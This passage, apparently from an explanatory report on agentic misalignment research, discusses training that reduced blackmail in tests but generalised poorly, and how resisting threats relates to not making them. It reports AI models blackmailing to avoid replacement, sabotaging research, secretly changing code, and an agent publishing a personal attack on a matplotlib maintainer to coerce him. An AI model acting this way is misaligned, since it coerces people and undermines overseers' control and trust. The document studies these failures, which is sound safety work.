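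The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting temptations like those in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Its average rate of misbehaviour on those tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the system's values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour as much and led to better results on a broader assessment.

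A model can therefore pass the blackmail test and still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from the tests, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that later Claude system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes about new models, also describe substantial progress on the blackmail tests. But the researchers found other failures in models from several developers, such as secretly changing code. They also cite a real incident in which a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. As in implicit extortion,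 the agent used harm itself as the means of pressure.

Some developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave. Lynch and colleagues quote Anthropic's document, Claude's Constitution, which prohibits Claude from deceiving or manipulating its "principal hierarchy" (roughly, the people and organisations it works for) or sabotaging their tasks. Blackmailing Kyle would break these rules. But these rules alone don't determine whether Claude could threaten an outsider while negotiating for a user. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, but Lynch and colleagues say Google has published nothing comparable for its Gemini models.

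### How training for one aim could affect the other

An entry on coercion in PromptRiskDB, a database of AI risks, calls for designs that stop AI systems from "exploiting, or being susceptible to," coercive tactics. These are separate aims, since a system may refuse every threat but still threaten others to get what it wants, or give in to threats even though it never makes any.

Some ways of resisting threats conflict with the aim of not making them. For example, a target can deter threateners by preparing to retaliate, but a plan to retaliate is itself a threat. Developers who train a system to protect itself this way also teach it to threaten, while forbidding all threats removes this protection. A system can avoid the conflict by refusing to give in, adopting surrogate goals, or accepting unfair demands only some of the time, because none of these requires it to plan harm.

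Reducing how much a model minds being replaced could also serve both aims. The blackmail tests suggest that a model that minds being replaced may make threats to prevent it. A model that minded less would have less reason to make threats and would be harder to extort by threatening to shut it down.

A surrogate goal alone does not make a system resist threats or stop it from making them, since the system should still give in as often as before. Oesterheld and colleagues checked for some related side effects by asking models whether they agreed with 197 statements, including some that expressed Machiavellian or psychopathic attitudes. They found that their methods changed the answers little or not at all. This is only weak evidence about threats, because a model's opinions may not predict what it does when it has something to gain.

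Training a system to refuse to give in to threats may also fail to carry over to situations in which it could make threats itself, just as training on test-like scenarios did little to improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior in other situations. Teaching the reasons against extortion might work better, since explanations helped more than examples in Anthropic's experiments. Researchers could test this directly by training models to refuse to give in to threats, some with those reasons and some without, and then putting them in Alex's position.
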